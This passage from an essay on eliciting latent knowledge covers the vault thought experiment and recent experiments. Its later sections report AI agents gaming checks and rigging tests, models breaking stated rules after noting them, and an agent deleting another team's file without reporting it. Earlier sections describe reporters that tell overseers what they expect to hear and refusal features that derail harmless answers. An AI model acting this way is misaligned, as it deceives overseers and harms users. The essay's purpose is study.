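In the vault, a question can settle whether H wants the diamond or just a picture of it. H says "the diamond". The AI now has to choose a plan, and $p$ becomes its confidence that the plan will give H the diamond. That figure depends on the AI's translation. Let the loss be 60 and the cost of a question still 1. For Plan B:

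- Under the direct translator, the diamond has only a 20% chance of staying, so the expected loss is $0.8\times 60=48$. The AI should certainly not go ahead without consulting H.
- Under the human simulator, the plan scores 0.989, so the expected loss is $0.011\times 60=0.66$. The AI sees no need to bother H.

Requiring the AI to always ask would not fix this, because H would watch the predicted video, see a diamond and approve the plan. Clarifying questions help when the AI lacks information that H has, but here H is the one missing information. Asking "May I replace the camera feed with a recording?" would help, but only because the AI would be honestly reporting what it plans to do.

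Byrnes discusses a similar limit in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). An approval-directed agent judges each plan by what H thinks of it now, not by what H will think after the agent carries it out. A plan to brainwash H therefore scores badly, however happy H would be afterwards. But an AI inventing new technology might consider "exploring metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up to be meaningless to H. The AI might also have to evaluate billions of plans, so a learned imitation of H would have to do most of the judging, and the imitation would understand no more than H does.

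One commenter answered that the AI must have built such a concept out of simpler ones, so it could either explain the concept step by step or accept a refusal. That rule is sensible where refusing does little harm. But in the vault H can't understand either plan, so under this rule H would reject both, including the one that guards the diamond.

H might instead order the AI to be honest about its plans. Herd counts this option among the advantages of an AI that follows instructions, and would also have the AI predict the results of major requests before carrying them out. This works if the AI already uses "honest" to mean what H means by it. If it learned the word from answers that people had marked as honest, it might sincerely obey the order and still say what a person who had watched the video would say.

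| Route | What it removes from the translation | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | H's long-term values, and mistakes that H can notice and put right | whether H is really informed and in control, and what has gone wrong when everything looks fine |
| Following instructions | most of H's wants beyond the present task | who really sent the instruction, and whether the result is what H meant |
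| Asking | doubt about which outcome H wants | whether a plan that H cannot follow will bring that outcome about |

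## What experiments on language models show

The vault and its predictor are imaginary, but researchers can look for translators and simulators in real language models. They can read every number the model computes and ask it questions whose answers they already know. These experiments test only networks that people have built, while a worst-case method would have to work on any possible network.

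### Concepts that different minds may share

Translation might turn out to be nearly free. Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, has also given a reason to expect this, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost everything about it that matters outside the box depends on a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure. Write $X$ for the details of a system, $Y$ for something far away from it, and $f(X)$ for a good summary. Then

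$$P(Y \mid X)\approx P(Y \mid f(X))$$

A mind that keeps only the summary still predicts $Y$ almost as well. Which summaries work depends on the world, so Wentworth expects many different minds, including AIs, to settle on the same ones. If "diamond" is one of these summaries, a capable predictor will have a variable for diamonds, and a translator only has to find it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted part of this in a 2024 exchange with Wentworth. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts about what one can do, and the least in concepts that depend on how the mind using them works. He puts human values and corrigibility in this last group. His example of such a concept is "easy to understand". An AI that experiences nothing like effort might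 lack this concept, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them.

Wentworth replied more than a year later that "easy for a human to understand" could still be a natural concept for any mind that predicts humans, but that the AI would use it to predict people, not to guide its own thinking. Another participant expected a good predictor of people to contain fairly explicit variables for what they value, and saw little reason for those variables to resemble the AI's own goals. The two sides hardly differ on this point. Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning could reliably point an AI at a concept its builders chose, and Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to do that either.

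The natural abstraction hypothesis weakens the worry that a translator must grow more complicated as the AI's model grows. But it doesn't make the translator the only simple reporter available, because natural abstractions would help the human simulator too. Language models learn mostly from what people write, and "what a person would conclude from this" is an excellent summary for predicting that text.

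### Models that err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob", then looked for the right answers inside them. When the name is Bob, the model in the arithmetic task accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and the model in a geography task says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is in the eastern one. Eight base models and 12 tasks gave 96 of these "quirky" models.

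As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of one layer's activations and returns a score, here for whether a statement is true. In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tried them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and a probe with correct labels and Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on hers. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. The share of the gap that it recovered was

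$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx 0.76$$

or 75% by the paper's own calculation. Without the jump from easy to hard questions, the figure was 89%. Recovery also rose with the ability of the base model. So the models' activations often carried the right answer while their output was wrong.

Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues point out that training on Alice's questions doesn't determine which of these a probe learns, because in her prompts the correct answer and the model's output are the same. This is a small-scale version of the ambiguity in ELK, and choosing a sensible layer was enough to resolve it in most of these models.

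They also tried a method that needs no labels. It looks for a score that behaves like a probability, so that the scores of a statement and its negation add up to one. These probes rarely tracked the model's output, but they recovered only 54% of the gap. When the team trained the probes on all the questions, including the hard ones, recovery fell to 15%.

A simple anomaly detector did better. The team fitted it to the probes' scores on Alice's easy questions, and it then distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Like the mechanistic anomaly detection ARC hopes for, it needed no examples of bad behaviour, but it relied on statistics rather than on an explanation of why the model answers as it does.

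Some of the success may come from how little Mallen and colleagues changed the models. Most of the experiments altered only a small set of added weights. When they retrained all the weights, the best probe's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. On one model, varying the wording of the questions cut the average recovery across methods from 63% to 41%, and ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness raised it back to 61%. A model that had learned from flawed feedback throughout its training might store the truth in a less accessible form, or not store it at all.

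Because Alice is never wrong, a probe that read "what Alice would say" from the activations would score as well on Bob's questions as one that read the truth. The experiment therefore shows that a model can encode the right answer without giving it, but it can't distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of a well-informed person. Distinguishing them would require an Alice who is right about every easy question and wrong about some hard ones.

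### Students with fallible teachers

At about the same time, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied teachers that do make mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they had a small model label examples and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The small model represented human supervisors, and the large one represented a future AI that knows more than they do.

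The students usually outperformed their teachers. A plausible reason is that the large model had already learned much of what the task required, and the labels mainly served to specify which task to do. When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a teacher of about GPT-2's ability, with an extra training term that let it disagree confidently with the teacher, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks but stayed well short of what it could do with correct labels.

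As with the mislabelled videos of the vault, a teacher's random errors may do little harm, but a student can learn to copy errors that follow a rule, such as rejecting every long essay. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be much better at predicting human errors than GPT-4 was at predicting a small model's errors, because they will have read so much human writing. Their results may therefore be too optimistic about the case that matters for ELK.

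*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives some theory for this. It traces the main limits to the quality of the weak teacher and to the training objective, and warns that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes. For one kind of task it proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree:

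$$\text{error}_{\text{student}}\;\le\;\text{error}_{\text{teacher}}-\text{disagreement}$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's disagreement with the teacher is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly, such as a human simulator, has zero disagreement, so the guarantee gives it no improvement.

### Secrets that researchers planted

Later experiments test whether researchers can extract something a model has learned to hide. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a game like Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to work it out.

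Cywiński and colleagues then tried to recover the word by questioning the model and by examining its activations. One tool, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activations into guesses about the next word. Another, the sparse autoencoder, splits activations into many components in the hope that each will stand for one concept. Both approaches worked, though the researchers call this a proof of concept and propose harder cases.

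Quirky models remain a standard test. *MechELK* (2026) uses them alongside a set of questions that tend to elicit popular falsehoods, on open models with up to 70 billion parameters. It also counts false alarms, where a method reports hidden knowledge that isn't there. This is useful because a reporter that announced thefts whether or not they had happened would not help the vault's owner.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) makes the reporter a second personality within the model, with direct access to the model's internal states. Most tools of this kind instead train a separate decoder to read activations. Using a second personality may make the knowledge easier to reach, but it doesn't guarantee that the second personality will report it. If trainers can reward only the disclosures they can confirm, it may learn to disclose whatever they expect to hear.

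In most of these studies, the researchers planted the secret or the error, so they knew when they had found it. The studies show that today's models often contain recoverable information that their answers leave out. In no comparable experiment has a method recovered a fact that nobody planted and nobody could confirm.

### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language. Some of these are trained decoders that answer questions about the activations, much as ARC's reporter would. Researchers usually train them on facts they already know, such as the contents of the model's instructions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this restricts training to cases where someone can obtain the right answer. The decoder then has to generalise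 to all other cases, and the argument about human simulators applies to it unchanged.

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, avoids labels. It consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

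$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\text{reconstructor}(z)\rVert^2$$

so the pair does well if the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Nobody has to judge whether the text is true. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The team checked some of the descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, converted the edited text back into an activation and pushed the model in that direction. About half the time, the line then ended in something like "mouse" or "house". So the descriptions are loosely connected to what the model does next.

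The descriptions also contain invented details. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, a description might mention a particular king who isn't in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that specific claims like this usually fit the passage's theme, and are more often true when they recur across neighbouring words.

A tool like this might be a human simulator, but its training objective is better than human ratings in one respect. A predictor that internally represents the feed swap has different activations on the night it happens. If the verbaliser produced "the diamond is safe" on both nights, the activations from one of them would be harder to reconstruct. The reconstruction error would therefore penalise that answer, which human approval never does.

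The penalty may be tiny, however. If the swap accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations, leaving it out lowers the score by at most 0.001, on a scale where the best tools reach about 0.8. The verbaliser and the reconstructor could also develop a private code, as in ARC's counterexample to rewarding useful variation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective makes the text readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by penalising drift that goes too far and by starting both models on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text. These summaries contain what a good reader would get from the page, so the verbaliser begins close to a human simulator and training has to move it away from there.

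The tool seems to extract a real theme from the activation and fill in the rest with details a reader would find plausible, which would explain the invented kings. This is harmless when someone can compare the description with the passage, as with the dynasty. But if the question were whether the feed was live, the plausible detail would be the reassuring answer that it was.

The tools have nevertheless become useful in practice. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards research that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. Turning internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough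 to be a primary line of defence. Simpler tools are also improving. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a lens that more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### What models represent about their users

An AI that serves its operator also needs an accurate picture of the operator. There is some evidence that models form such pictures, since the natural language autoencoder's descriptions include user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation.

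A model's picture of the user can be wrong. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced the vodka with champagne. They eventually found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the replies in the original language. This looks like the apples case, because a false theory about the user led the model to an answer that the user couldn't have wanted.

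Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied the opposite situation, where the model can easily identify what the user wants. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the fall to features that respond to harm and to refusal, which together stopped the model from attending to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

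The model was clearly able to answer, and misunderstanding the user's wishes doesn't explain its errors. It scored close to chance, which fits an interrupted search for the answer better than a deliberate choice of the wrong one. Goel and colleagues present this work as preliminary. Both studies also deal with fairly simple facts about a user, such as their occupation or stated purpose, which are much easier to identify than what they would want on reflection.

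### Agents that satisfy the checker

*Reward hacking* is satisfying the check on a task without doing what the person who set it wanted. It is the nearest thing in current practice to choosing Plan B. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents do it. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covered 20 models in early December 2026, the figure for each model is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

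| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one of the failures described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

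All these models can discuss the difference between passing a test and doing a job, so the large spread in their cheating rates probably has more to do with how developers trained them than with which concepts they have. But the averages don't show how each model's cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model would score 8% if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, and also if it always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. The second pattern would suggest that it had misunderstood those two tasks.

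Agents also fail users in ways other than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, roughly meaning that the agent did more than anyone had asked, and only 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may notice an unwanted change to their files more readily than a rigged test. But overeagerness often looks like a mistake about the scope of a request.

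### Misreading a want, or not being moved by it

An agent that satisfies the checker but not the user may have misread what the user wants, or it may have understood and done something else. Only a misreading is a failure of translation, so a better translation wouldn't help in the second case.

A simple calculation shows how an experiment could separate the two. Let $m$ be the share of runs in which the agent misreads the task and therefore cheats, and $u$ the share of the remaining runs in which it cheats anyway. The overall rate is

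$$c=m+(1-m)\,u$$

Suppose the researchers tell the agent plainly that the user doesn't want the shortcut, and the agent understands. This should bring $m$ to zero and leave $u$. If the cheating rate falls from 8% to 6%, then $u$ is 6% and $m$ is about 2%, so most of the cheating was not due to misreading. The method is imperfect because the warning may also lower $u$ by making the agent suspect that someone is watching.

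*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses nearly this design. It places detectable shortcuts in realistic programming tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, so it can test whether a general instruction stops the agent from using shortcuts that the instruction doesn't mention. An agent that understood what the user wanted should need only the general instruction.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated without having seen anyone else do so. These agents may have taken this literally. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. They too may have made a reasonable, if mistaken, inference about what the user would tolerate.

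But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". An agent trying to do what the user wanted, but unsure what that was, should have treated the label as valuable information. The label had some effect, since nearly every agent copied the same cheat when it was labelled "accepted". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Misreading may explain some of the difference between these rates, but it doesn't explain well why so many agents persisted.

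In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined what models write before and after they cheat. The models had to break into a simulated system within set rules, and every model sometimes broke them. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less. When researchers asked the models about it afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding.

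In other runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and carried them out anyway. That is close to failing the change-of-course test, although rules in a prompt are only evidence of what the evaluators would object to. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them, which is harder to classify. It misread the evaluators if it believed they would approve of the exception, but not if it wanted the flag that the task asked for and found a justification.

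Written reasoning can't settle all such cases, since models often wrote nothing about the action that broke the rules. Still, the reasoning and Vaid's results together make misreading an unlikely explanation for most of the clear-cut cheating. The models have the ordinary human distinction between a program that works and one that merely passes its tests, but many don't reliably act on it, as one might expect after training that rewarded passing the tests. This supports a point on which Yudkowsky and Wentworth agree, that a model can share the operator's concepts and still pursue something else.

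### Questions without an answer key

These experiments depend on somebody knowing the answer. Mallen and colleagues had the correct sums, and Efroni planted the shortcuts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether a model privately believed that it was being tested, but nobody can observe that belief, so they had no known answer to compare against. They instead checked whether the tool reported the belief more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. It did, which is good indirect evidence, but a tool that guessed what a reader would suspect from the transcript could produce the same pattern.

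More data of the same kind doesn't remove the limitation. If a reporter answers 3,000 randomly chosen, checkable questions without a mistake, its error rate on questions like those is very probably below 0.1%, but a perfect human simulator would do just as well.

Measured cheating rates are also incomplete. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. If an agent fooled both the checker and the researchers, the run would count as an honest success, and a more capable agent may do this more often.

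Researchers can withhold answers they know to partly test whether a model is simulating its supervisors. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can answer, and the experts then grade the result. If the model is right where its supervisors were wrong, it isn't simulating them, though it might be simulating an expert. Predictions about the future are a stricter test, because there is no expert to imitate at the time of training. But even predictions cover only questions that some later event will settle, which excludes a theft that nobody ever discovers.
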